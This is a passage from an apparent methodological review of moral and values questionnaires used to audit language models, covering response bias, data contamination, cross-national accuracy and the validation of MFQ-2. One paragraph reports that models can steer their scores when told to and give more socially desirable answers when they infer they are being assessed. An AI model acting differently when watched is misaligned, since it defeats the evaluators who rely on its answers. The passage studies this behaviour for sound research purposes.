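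Many auditors deal with unstable answers by repeating the questions, which averages out randomness but does not remove a preference for high numbers or for the first option. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a measure of the scores' dependability only from .347 to .365. They also cite an experiment that used GPT-4 as a judge and compared two ways of using the same budget. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5% of the time when the researchers varied the order of the options, and 60.9% when they only repeated the question. The difference is small, but it favours using an audit's budget on different orders and wordings.

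### Whether models recognise the questionnaires

MFQ-1 has been online for years, so it is probably in models' training data. A model that recognised the items could give the answers expected of a well-behaved chatbot, or repeat a profile from a published paper. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for signs of prior exposure to four questionnaires, including MFQ-1 and an older questionnaire on Schwartz's values.

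When given an MFQ-1 item and a list of the five foundations, the models picked the right foundation with an average accuracy of .95, compared with .20 for guessing. They were much worse at recalling the text. They filled in an item's missing keyword correctly 35% of the time. When asked to write out an item from its number alone, they produced sentences that were less similar to the real item than a general description of its foundation is.

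The high score for matching items to foundations is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model could match a statement about respect for authority to the label "authority" from the wording alone. Recall of the wording is a better test. The models supplied 57% of the missing keywords correctly for the values questionnaire, considerably more than for MFQ-1. Han and colleagues point out that researchers cite the values questionnaire more often. Recall also varied widely between models. GPT-5 supplied 79% of the missing keywords across the four questionnaires, so recognition may become a bigger problem as models improve.

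Han and colleagues also asked the models to choose answers that would produce a given score. On MFQ-1 they missed the target by 0.68 points on average, compared with about 2.17 for random answers. This shows that models can steer their scores when told to, but not that they do so in an ordinary audit. There is some evidence that they do on personality tests. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite an experiment in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that someone was assessing them. If the same happens with moral questions, care and fairness scores would probably rise most, since few people disapprove of compassion.

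### Scores compared with advice on dilemmas

For an audit to be useful, a model's scores should predict how it treats the people who use it. Jung and colleagues tested this by asking the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas. In one, a woman must decide whether to tell her colleagues about an event that her boss deliberately kept from them. Keeping quiet counts as favouring authority. GPT-4o, which was not one of the tested models, judged which side each piece of advice took, and its judgments matched those of two human readers in 88 of 100 cases.

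The table gives the share of dilemmas in which the models' advice favoured each foundation. It covers 16 models and excludes Centaur, which did not follow the instructions well enough.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average across models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 56% | 44% to 64% |
| Fairness | 43 | 65% | 59% to 71% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% | 32% to 46% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% | 23% to 34% |
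| Purity | 44 | 51% | 39% to 57% |

Jung and colleagues then ranked the models by their MFQ-1 scores and by their advice. For all five foundations, the correlation between the two rankings was negative or only weakly positive. Knowing which of two models scored higher on authority therefore did little or nothing to predict which would more often advise people to defer to a boss.

The design could have missed a real link. The models' advice was quite similar, particularly on authority and fairness, so there were few differences for the questionnaire to predict. With 16 models, a rank correlation must reach about .50 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could easily go undetected.

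Some of the dilemmas also match the questionnaire poorly. In one of the care dilemmas, a normally gentle family dog bites a child, and the owner wonders whether to have it put down. Advice to spare the dog counts against care, but a model could give that advice because it agrees with one of MFQ-1's own care items, that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. One purity dilemma is about whether to confront a friend over body odour, which has little to do with chastity or God's approval. The study gives auditors good reason not to assume a link between MFQ-1 scores and advice, but it does not rule one out.

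The results for sexism and racism are more worrying because those questionnaires could mislead auditors about harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism scale, yet it filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, which can count against female applicants. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but show a wider gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to White and to Black people. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safeguards that an ordinary request for a letter does not. Most MFQ-1 items are milder, but a few, such as the one about men and women having different roles, might also trigger them.

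Jung and colleagues did find the links between questionnaires that psychologists would expect. Models with higher authority scores also scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and models with higher fairness scores scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). They take this as support for the tests, but the evidence is weak because neither correlation passes the usual two-sided significance test with 17 models. A habit of agreeing could also produce the positive correlation, since agreement raises the score on every MFQ-1 authority item and most benevolent sexism items, but it could not easily produce the negative one.

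### Abstract values and concrete judgments

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to MFQ-1 with their judgments of 68 vignettes about wrongdoing, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. In people, the two are correlated, so those who rate fairness as important on MFQ-1 also tend to judge the runner harshly. Nunes and colleagues called a model a hypocrite if its judgments of the vignettes did not follow from the values it endorsed in the abstract.

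In one experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now obsolete, completed the MFQ-1 questionnaire and a set of moral vignettes in a single conversation, 200 times each. Half of the runs began with the questionnaire and half with the vignettes. Within each test, the models were often about as consistent as people. GPT-4's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, averaged .81 on MFQ-1 and .72 on the vignettes, while Claude's averaged .46 and .91. The human averages were .74 and .87. GPT-4's answers to MFQ-1 were more consistent when the questionnaire came first.

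The models' MFQ-1 scores barely predicted their answers on the other test, which measured how harshly they judged each type of wrongdoing. The five scores explained at most about 10% of the variation in those judgments, and usually less than 8%, compared with 17% to 38% in people. GPT-4's loyalty score did predict its ratings of disloyal acts. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of impure acts, but also of every other kind of act, which suggests that in some runs Claude gave higher numbers throughout.

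This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Nunes and colleagues treated each run as a separate respondent, but runs of one model differ only through the randomness in its output and the order of the questions. People differ in upbringing, religion and politics, which affect both their abstract values and their concrete judgments. A model with firm and coherent values would give nearly the same answers in every run, leaving almost no variation for its scores to explain. The method would therefore find low percentages in a very consistent model as well as in a hypocritical one. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different models.

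Chetvergov and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using Schwartz's ten original values. The models completed a 40-item values questionnaire and wrote free answers to 5,144 situations involving everyday, moral or AI-related choices. A separate program identified the values expressed in each answer. For the 14 models with enough data, the median correlation between a model's ranking of values on the questionnaire and in its free answers was .037, so the questionnaire ranking was practically no help in predicting the other.

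The questionnaire items and the situations were about different things, and the program found no value in almost half of the answers. Both problems would lower the correlation. However, when the models rated ready-made responses to the same situations, the values in the highly rated responses correlated at .43 with those in the models' free answers. The program's errors are therefore unlikely to fully explain the near-zero correlation, although the .43 is higher partly because both measures used the same situations.

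One of the situations concerns a person facing divorce. When GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rated five responses one at a time, it gave the highest rating to one about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between responses in pairs, it preferred a different one, whichever order they came in. When it wrote its own response, it recommended seeing a lawyer and making a plan. A person could reasonably give all three pieces of advice, but an auditor who inferred the model's values from only one of these answers would describe the model differently depending on which one they used.

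### Evidence that the scores carry information

Some researchers have found that models' answers fit together much as people's do. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the 57-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's 19 values. They used five prompts and questioned each model 300 times. The results depended on the prompt, and matched people's closely when it told the model to answer as someone who prizes a particular value. A model told to prize tradition, for example, would be expected to rate conformity high and novelty low.

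This is an achievement, since the prompt names one value and the model has to work out the other 18. It shows that the model has learned how values go together in people. But the researchers chose the central value of each profile, so the result does not show what the model favours without being told. The same limit applies to a 2023 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. As Jung and colleagues note, that study created its sample by giving the models random personas, and its results may depend on the choice of personas. Studies of this kind are better evidence of whether models can describe groups of people than of whether they have a bias of their own.

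The best evidence that ratings predict behaviour comes from Chetvergov and colleagues. They had models rate ready-made responses one at a time and later choose between two of them. Of the 35 configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers, and all 17 chose the response they had rated higher more often than chance. Ten of these results passed every check the researchers had set in advance, including that the effect hold across four collections of situations. A typical model among the ten chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

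A preference for one position cannot explain this result, because each pair appeared in both orders. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain it either, since that would raise the ratings of both responses equally. These models have preferences that carry over from one task to another, at least when the responses are the same. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that bias outweighs traits, because they asked about broad traits, using items about parties and worries that hardly apply to a model.

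The carry-over is narrower than most audits assume. Chetvergov and colleagues asked about particular responses to particular situations, and then about a choice between those same responses. An auditor using MFQ-1, by contrast, asks about chastity or national history and draws conclusions about essays, advice and political arguments. Other researchers whom Didenko and colleagues cite compared the values that models state with their ratings of related actions, or with how much they give away in a donation task. Most of the correlations were below about .3, and some were negative.

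## How accurately models estimate the moral values of different nations

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting a model's own moral answers by asking it how other people would answer. For example, they can compare a model's estimate of how Moroccans respond to a statement about chastity with a survey of Moroccans. This comparison measures how accurately the model describes people, but it doesn't directly measure which values the model itself favours.

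Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari used MFQ-2 to run this check on 48 countries in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026). Graham had led the work on MFQ-1, and Atari had led the work on MFQ-2.

### The 48-country comparison

The human data came from 90,802 people who rated MFQ-2's statements from 1 to 5. PsyPost reports that the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex makeup. Without weighting, a sample with too many young people would make a country look less traditional than it is. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, found that older Americans and Britons scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality.

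Zewail's team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each statement, and repeated every question ten times, which produced 103,680 estimates. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

They measured the overall error for each country as a Euclidean distance:

d = √[(e₁ − h₁)² + (e₂ − h₂)² + … + (e₆ − h₆)²]

Here e is the model's estimate for one of the six foundations and h is the human average. A perfect estimate has a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is about 9.8. Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones. A model that is off by 0.5 on all six foundations has a distance of 1.22, while a model that is off by 1.5 on one foundation and right about the rest has a distance of 1.5. The simple sum of gaps that Abdulhai and colleagues used would reverse this ranking, giving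 the first model 3.0 and the second 1.5.

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers also checked whether the estimates were too high or too low, which the distance does not show. The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

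The errors also differed by foundation. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Westernized ones. Atari told IT Brief Australia, in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), that models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right, but those of Egypt and Turkey quite wrong. He has also suggested that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. Those countries are also rich and Western, so press freedom may not be the reason.

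To check whether language explained the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. These people answered in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the researchers questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

The team then repeated the test with data from 63 countries in 29 languages, using a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The errors were again large for non-Western populations, so it is unlikely that a few badly written MFQ-2 items produced the whole pattern. The two tests could still share a source of error, because people in some countries may give higher ratings on any questionnaire. A model that doesn't allow for this would underestimate their answers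 on both tests.

### Favouritism or too little difference between countries

Psychologists have found that people often overestimate good traits in groups like their own and underestimate them in others. Zewail's team suspected that models would do something similar, because most of their training data comes from Western societies. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the models merely underestimate how much countries differ.

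New Zealanders average 3.22 for loyalty on the MFQ-2, and Egyptians average 4.42. A model that estimated 3.8 for both would overestimate New Zealand by 0.58 and underestimate Egypt by 0.62, even if it had no bias in favour of New Zealanders. Researchers could distinguish pro-Western bias from a tendency to give different countries similar scores by comparing pairs of countries with nearly the same survey averages, one Western and one not. If models are biased in favour of the West, their estimates should still be higher for the Western country in each pair.

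"Stereotyping" is a slightly misleading word for at least one part of the result, the underestimates of purity. When Smith-Vaniz and colleagues asked models to answer as American conservatives, the models exaggerated conservatives' concern for purity and authority. If they exaggerated the traditionalism of Morocco or Nigeria in the same way, their purity estimates for those countries would be too high.

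Earlier studies found that models estimate the moral values of some countries more accurately than those of others. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), Ramezani and Xu found that English-language models captured the moral norms of rich Western countries better than those of other countries. In *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024), Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4's estimates correlated with survey data, and that the correlation was stronger for high-income countries.

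Strimling and colleagues also found that GPT-4's estimates placed countries almost entirely along one line from liberal to conservative, whereas people's actual opinions vary along two dimensions. They proposed that this explains some of the errors. A country's position on the line predicted its opinions on sexual and personal matters well, but its opinions on violence and dishonesty less well. A model that estimates a country's attitude to bribery from its conservatism about sex may therefore be wrong. The single line does not explain all the errors, because GPT-4 was still less accurate for poorer countries when the researchers looked at each kind of issue separately.

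Another possibility is that a model starts from its own usual answer and adjusts it too little for each country. If that answer is close to Western opinion, its estimates will be most accurate for Western countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, provide evidence about the starting point. They asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable various actions are, without telling it to answer for anyone else. They asked in the languages used for the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

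The model's answers also varied between languages, but they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than survey answers do. Its answers on bribery and tax cheating were almost equally negative in every language, and those on homosexuality, abortion and divorce clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries.

These were the model's own answers, so a mismatch with Egyptian opinion does not mean that the model is wrong about what Egyptians believe. Researchers could test the explanation by asking one model for its own answers and for its estimates of each country's answers, then checking whether the estimates err towards its own answers.

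### Models answering as people from 19 countries

Zewail's team asked models to estimate the average person's answer. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, instead told models to answer MFQ-2 as someone from a particular country. He tested six open models with prompts for 19 countries, collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country, and compared them with the human data from Atari and colleagues' study.

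The table gives each model's average error over the 19 countries. It also gives the number of items, out of 36, on which the country named in the prompt had a statistically significant effect on the model's answers.

| Model | Average error | Items on which the country mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 34 |
| Mistral 123B | 1.04 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.14 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | 21 |
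| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.01 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 | 2 |

Larger models were not reliably more accurate. In the Qwen and Llama families, the smaller model had the lower error. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters. Models that distinguished between countries on more items tended to have smaller errors.

The size of the errors is hard to interpret. Münker describes them as mean absolute differences between human and model responses. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot differ by more than 4, but seven of the 114 published differences do, the highest being 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. The figures may be sums over several scores. If each is the sum of the gaps on all six foundations, the overall average of 1.69 is an error of only about 0.28 points per foundation. Readers can still use the figures to rank models and countries if Münker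 calculated them all the same way.

Münker's figures do not support his conclusion that models represent Western populations better. The average error was 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones, and four of the six models were more accurate for Africa. Without Mistral 7B, by far the least accurate model, the gap is wider, with average errors of 0.90 for Africa and 1.17 for Europe. The errors were largest for Japan, at 2.97, and averaged 1.85 for the five Latin American countries.

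This conflicts with the finding that errors are largest in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail's team had much more human data and repeated its test with other people and another questionnaire, so its result deserves more weight. But the two studies gave different tasks to different models, and a model that estimates a national average well may still role-play an individual badly.

Münker also concludes that models lose the moral differences between countries. A plot of the averages supports this for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied much less between countries than people's did, especially on loyalty and authority. Mistral 7B's averages were more spread out, but this may be mostly noise, since the country made a significant difference on only two items.

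The country had a significant effect in 143 of the 216 combinations of model and item, about two thirds, although he writes that most results were not significant. The significance tests therefore do not show the general loss of variation that he describes. They also do not measure how much variation remains. They compare the differences between countries with the random variation in repeated answers for the same country, so a model whose answers hardly vary between repetitions can produce a significant result even if its differences between countries are tiny. Dividing the spread of a model's 19 national averages by the spread of the human averages would measure the remaining variation more directly.

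### Predicting answers and comparing values

Most of these findings do not depend on measurement invariance, that is, on whether the same rating means the same thing in Morocco as in Canada. A model that predicts how Moroccans will rate a statement only has to match the ratings they give, including any effect of the Arabic wording or of a local habit of agreeing.

A model can estimate a population's ratings wrongly without being wrong about the values behind them. In the earlier example, two populations had the same regard for purity, but the wording raised the second population's average score from 3.0 to 3.6. A model that estimated 3.0 for both would underestimate the second population's score by 0.6, but it would be right that the two care equally about purity. That error would matter to a pollster, but it would not show that the model understates how much the second population cares.

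| Finding | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Estimates of Moroccans' answers are too low | A match with Moroccans' raw answers |
| Estimates are further off for Nigeria than for Canada | Raw answers from equally representative samples |
| Within one country, estimates are too high for care and too low for purity | Raw answers |
| Models underestimate how much Moroccans care about morality | Evidence that the error isn't due to answering habits |
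| Models understate real differences in values between nations | Comparable means across countries |

UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Zewail as saying that models portray less WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they are. This is a stronger claim than that models mispredict questionnaire answers. MFQ-2 works better across countries than MFQ-1, but it has no reverse-keyed items, so a habit of giving high ratings could explain part of the gap between models' estimates and people's answers. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) normalises survey answers before comparing them with models' judgments, partly because people in some countries may avoid extreme ratings.

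Asking the questions in the local language gives a model the same wording that respondents saw, but it does not remove differences in how readily people agree with statements. Researchers could correct for this by centring both the human scores and the model's estimates, as they do with Schwartz's values. If a model still underestimated how highly Nigerians rate purity after centring, respondents' general habit of giving high ratings could not be the cause.

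Even then, purity scores would be difficult to compare across countries. The purity items include questions about virginity before marriage, foul language and a preference for natural medicines over identical synthetic ones. Support for natural medicine may reflect a concern with purity in one country and distrust of local pharmacies in another. The claim that a model underestimates Nigerians' answers to the purity items is therefore better supported than the claim that it underestimates their concern for purity.

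Comparing errors between countries also requires some care, because the answer scale limits how large they can be. Zakharin and Bates found that Americans' and Britons' care scores cluster near the top of the scale and their purity scores near the bottom. A model cannot greatly underestimate purity for people who score close to the minimum, but it can for a population that scores high. People also vary more in some countries than in others. A half-point error on loyalty is 0.5 standard deviations in New Zealand but 0.8 in Egypt, so errors measured in points can understate how unusual the estimated answer would be among Egyptians.

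### Online samples and newer models

Zewail's team asked models about the average person in each country, but collected its main human data online. People who complete online surveys may be better educated and more internationally connected than others in their country, and weighting by age and sex does not correct for this. In a country where many people are offline, the respondents are probably less traditional than the population. If so, the true average for purity is higher than the survey average, and the models underestimate it by more than the study reports. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for equality.

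A model's accuracy on a published questionnaire may also overstate how well it would do on new questions. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected ratings from people and models. The two sets of ratings were significantly less similar after the rewording, but the size of the drop varied by model. The team recommends that researchers check how well models match people for each new experiment.

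Zewail's team and Münker tested only models older than those most people use in late 2026. Newer models may know more about Morocco or Nigeria, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results for Lithuanian employees suggest that a newer release does not always imitate people better. A newer model could also score well by repeating the national averages for MFQ-2 that Atari and colleagues published in 2023. A fair test of current models would need newly written statements and new answers from people in each country.

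## Questionnaires built and tested across cultures

Atari and colleagues designed MFQ-2, the questionnaire behind the 48-country comparison, to fix the faults that made MFQ-1 unsuitable for comparing nations. Auditors who want a better human baseline could also use a questionnaire based on a theory of cooperation, or items that researchers in each society write themselves. For any of these, an auditor mainly needs to know who wrote the items, where people have answered them, whether national averages are comparable, and whether a model can give a meaningful answer.

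### The development of MFQ-2

The six researchers who developed MFQ-2 all worked in the United States, although they describe their team as culturally diverse. Atari drafted 20 to 25 items per foundation, the others added more, and after seven meetings they settled on 116 items. They dropped the relevance format, which had lowered MFQ-1's internal consistency. Survey researchers had warned them about the agree–disagree scale, and they replaced it with one from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well").

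They then cut the list in four rounds.

| Respondents | Items at the start | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| 840 people in India and the United States | 116 | 90 |
| 971 people in India, the United States and Iran | 90 | 71 |
| 1,549 people in the United States, Ecuador and China | 71 | 50, including one new item |
| 3,902 people in 19 other countries | 50 | 36 |

A later sample that included Canadians brings the total to 25 populations. The team chose Iran because MFQ-1 had done especially badly there, and Ecuador and China because they are culturally distant from the United States and from each other. Only 100 Iranians took part, because economic sanctions prevented the researchers from paying them.

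People outside the West therefore helped decide which items were kept, unlike with MFQ-1. But they chose from 116 items that psychologists in the United States had written to fit an existing theory. A moral concern missing from those items had almost no chance of being added later.

Scores on equality and proportionality, the two scales that replaced fairness, correlate at only .21 on average across the 19 countries, so splitting fairness makes sense in most of them. The correlation ranges from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. Atari and colleagues define equality as concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, but all six equality items are about how people should share money, rewards or resources. A model whose answers strongly support equal rights but allow unequal incomes would get a low equality score.

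### How well the six factors fit

When Atari and colleagues fitted the six-factor model to all 19 countries at once, with separate loadings and intercepts for each, CFI was .896, RMSEA .052 and SRMR .070. They call this strong evidence of configural invariance. The RMSEA and SRMR values support that conclusion, but CFI is below even the lenient cutoff of .90. MFQ-2 is still a clear improvement on the short form of MFQ-1, whose original model gave no usable estimates in Iurino and Saucier's study.

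The team also reports a much better CFI of .979, from a more flexible model that lets every item load on every factor and was fitted to answers pooled across countries. Even in that model, four items loaded more strongly on authority than on their own foundation. They include the loyalty item about members of a sports team being loyal to each other (.10 on loyalty and .36 on authority) and the purity item that compares the human body to a temple (.21 on purity and .37 on authority).

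The test was somewhat easier to pass than one might expect from the number of countries. The researchers used the same 3,902 people to choose the final 36 items and to test them, so some of the fit may come from quirks of that sample. Respondents in the 19 countries answered in only six languages: Spanish, French, Arabic, English, Japanese and Russian. The paper lists Spanish as the language of the Moroccan survey, which is either a misprint or a reason to doubt that the Moroccan respondents were typical of their country.

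### The alignment method

Questionnaires hardly ever have exactly equal intercepts in 19 countries, so Atari and colleagues used alignment, a method that Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén published in 2014. Alignment estimates each country's average on the construct even when some loadings and intercepts differ between countries.

Alignment starts from the configural model, in which the construct has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every country. Let an item's loading and intercept in this model be λ₀ and τ₀. If the analyst gives a country a different mean α and standard deviation s, they become

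λ = λ₀/s

τ = τ₀ − αλ

The changes offset one another, so the model fits equally well whatever values the analyst picks. Alignment uses this freedom to choose the means and standard deviations that make loadings and intercepts most alike across countries. It penalises each remaining difference by roughly its square root. One difference of 0.4 therefore adds less to the total penalty than four differences of 0.1 (0.63 against 1.26), so the method leaves most parameters nearly equal and a few clearly different.

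Suppose people in two countries answer six purity items, all with loadings of 1. People in the second country average 0.5 higher on five of the items and 1.1 higher on the sixth, perhaps because it was poorly translated. The countries' average raw scores differ by 0.6. Alignment estimates the difference as 0.5, because five items then match perfectly and only the sixth is off, by 0.6.

Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, warn that any comparison between cultures is open to item bias. Alignment reduces that risk only when the biased items are a minority. If translation adds 0.5 to the scores on five of six purity items, the aligned scores will show a 0.5 difference in purity that isn't real, and the one unbiased item will appear to be the biased one.

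### Which averages are comparable

Muthén and Asparouhov suggested that alignment is trustworthy when no more than 25% of the parameters differ. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of six items in each of 19 countries. The table shows how many differed and how strongly each foundation's scores rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States. Cultural distance is an index that runs from 0, for identical populations, to 1.

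| Foundation | Unequal intercepts | Share | Correlation with cultural distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% | .16 |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% | .18 |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% | .15 |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% | .16 |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% | .25 |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% | .43 |

Purity varies most with cultural distance, and its averages are the least comparable. Loyalty ranks second in both respects, and one more unequal intercept would have put it over the threshold. Auditors most need these two foundations when they ask whether a model's values are Western.

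Atari and colleagues conclude that the first five foundations can be compared reliably and advise caution with purity. They attribute purity's problem mostly to Argentina, which had six unequal intercepts, and Chile, which had four. But the other 35 of the 45 unequal intercepts came from the other 17 countries. The item about the body as a temple had the most unequal parameters, with 10.

Purity does better on other measures. Only three of its 114 loadings differed, so 21% of its loadings and intercepts combined were unequal, which is under the threshold. A second statistic, R², estimates how much of the variation in intercepts between countries comes from real differences in the construct, and for purity it is .989. Many of the unequal intercepts may therefore be small compared with the differences between nations. An auditor can be fairly confident that Egyptians, who average 4.19, value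 purity more than the Irish, who average 2.51. Argentina's average of 2.60 is far too close to Ireland's for the difference to be interpreted.

### Later evidence on MFQ-2

Reliability follows a similar pattern. *The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) reports an average alpha of .86 for care and .72 for purity across 20 nations, with purity as low as .65 in Japan and Saudi Arabia. Nineteen of the 20 samples match those of the original study in size and are probably the same people, so this is not a replication.

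Evidence from new respondents is more useful. Zakharin and Bates confirmed the six factors in Britain and the United States, although loyalty to country again separated from loyalty to clan. In Turkey, the flexible version of the six-factor model fitted the answers of 1,099 adults very well (CFI .990, RMSEA .030). The stricter version, in which each item loads only on its own foundation, fitted less well (RMSEA about .073). The Turkish answers did not divide into individualizing and binding foundations. Some estimated correlations between those two groups were above 1, and a single general factor described the answers about as well. Atari and colleagues likewise found a single cluster in 16 of their 19 countries.

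Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, mention further validations in Poland and Italy. Their paper, from March 2026, is a study protocol, written before any data were collected. They plan to recruit about 1,200 Germans, develop the model on half the sample and check it on the other half, and test whether loyalty splits in two. They expect that purity and loyalty may work less well in a secular society, and they specify in advance when they may drop an item. Their answer scale has seven points and the original has five, so an auditor could not compare the German averages directly with the published ones.

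The German protocol also includes checks for a newer problem, which is participants having AI agents fill in the survey. Participants must unscramble a nonsense word before they begin, and at the end they report whether an AI agent answered for them. If enough respondents do this, an auditor who compares a model with "Germans" will partly be comparing it with other models.

MFQ-2 predicts people's other attitudes better than MFQ-1 does. In the study of 1,410 people that included Canadians, its scores explained an average of 37% of the variation in 30 measures such as empathy and religiosity, compared with 30% for MFQ-1. Strangely, though, purity scores correlated with psychopathy (.43), and equality scores correlated with the belief that qualifications and achievements should decide who gets what (.42). Respondents who tend to agree with any statement could produce both results.

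### MFQ-2 as a test for models

Better validation among people does not remove a model's response bias, and MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items that would expose it. Another problem is that many of the items are about feelings. The researchers wrote them that way deliberately, because moral foundations theory treats moral judgment as quick and emotional. For example, respondents rate how well they are described by statements about being upset by foul language or feeling good when cheaters get caught.

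About nine of the 36 items ask for feelings of this kind: three for purity, two each for care and proportionality, one each for equality and loyalty, and none for authority. If a chatbot said it had no feelings and rated those nine items 1 and the other 27 items 4, it would score 4.0 on authority, 3.5 on equality and loyalty, 3.0 on care and proportionality, and 2.5 on purity. An auditor might describe it as a secular authoritarian, although it gave the same rating to every item it treated as a moral question.

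Auditors could avoid this by rewriting the items as general statements, such as "Swearing is wrong." They would then need to collect new answers from people, because the published averages are based on answers to the original wording.

### The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire

*Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) starts from a different theory, that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some evolved and some invented. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven such problems, and predicts that each will give rise to its own moral domain.

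| Domain | Problem of cooperation | Behaviour that people should praise |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources among relatives | Caring for kin |
| Group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | Loyalty and solidarity |
| Reciprocity | Stopping people from taking without giving | Returning favours |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by displaying strength | Bravery |
| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | Respect and humility |
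| Fairness | Dividing something that several people want | Splitting it evenly |
| Property | Avoiding fights over things that someone already has | Not stealing |

Curry and colleagues deliberately left care and purity out of their questionnaire. They argue that harm cannot be a domain of its own because people judge it by its context, condemning murder but often approving of punishment or self-defence. They make much the same argument about purity. In their view, avoiding rotten fruit is not a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering one's mouth is, because it puts other people at risk.

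The theory's best cross-cultural support comes from an earlier analysis of anthropologists' written accounts of 60 societies. In these accounts, every recorded moral judgment of the seven kinds of behaviour was positive, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world. This is a broader base than MFQ-1 had. Although the analysis shows that people nearly everywhere praise bravery and loyalty, a questionnaire item about bravery can still mean different things in two languages.

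The questionnaire was first developed in Britain. Curry and Chesters, both at British universities, wrote 57 relevance items and 97 agree-or-disagree statements that avoid mentioning modern technology and governments, so that anyone at any time could in principle understand them. The team then used answers from 1,392 British adults to choose three items per domain in each format. Respondents answer on a sliding scale from 0 to 100.

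According to *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, the relevance items fitted the seven-domain model in the original research, but the agree-or-disagree statements and the full questionnaire did not. MFQ-1 also had a problem with differences between formats. The relevance items fitted well in Turkey too, and both formats fitted well in a sample of 693 Italians. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, which examines a Persian version, notes that there are few data from outside the place where the theory was developed.

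Each of these studies tests whether the seven domains appear in one country, but none tests whether a score of 70 on deference means the same in Italy as in Turkey. The 63-country data that Zewail's team used might allow such a test. Until someone runs it, there is less evidence that this questionnaire's national averages are comparable than there is for MFQ-2's, and much less evidence that its loadings are comparable than there is for those of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

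For audits, the cooperation questionnaire has the advantage of a closer link to behaviour than MFQ-2. The 1,099 Turks also played two games in which some players' choices were paid out in real money. Total scores on the questionnaire's relevance items correlated at .22 with how much people contributed to a shared pool and at .15 with how much they gave to a stranger. MFQ-2's total score correlated at .06 with contributions, though MFQ-2 better predicted religiosity, political ideology and other attitudes. These links with behaviour are weak, and they were found in people, so an auditor would have to check separately whether they hold for models.

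The statements suit models somewhat better than MFQ-2's items do. For example, a model doesn't need a family to agree or disagree that people should always put their family's interests first. The original pool contained some reverse-keyed items. An auditor should check how these are spread across the domains, because if one domain has nearly all of them, a model that agrees with everything will seem to reject that domain and endorse the other six.

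### Items written separately in each society

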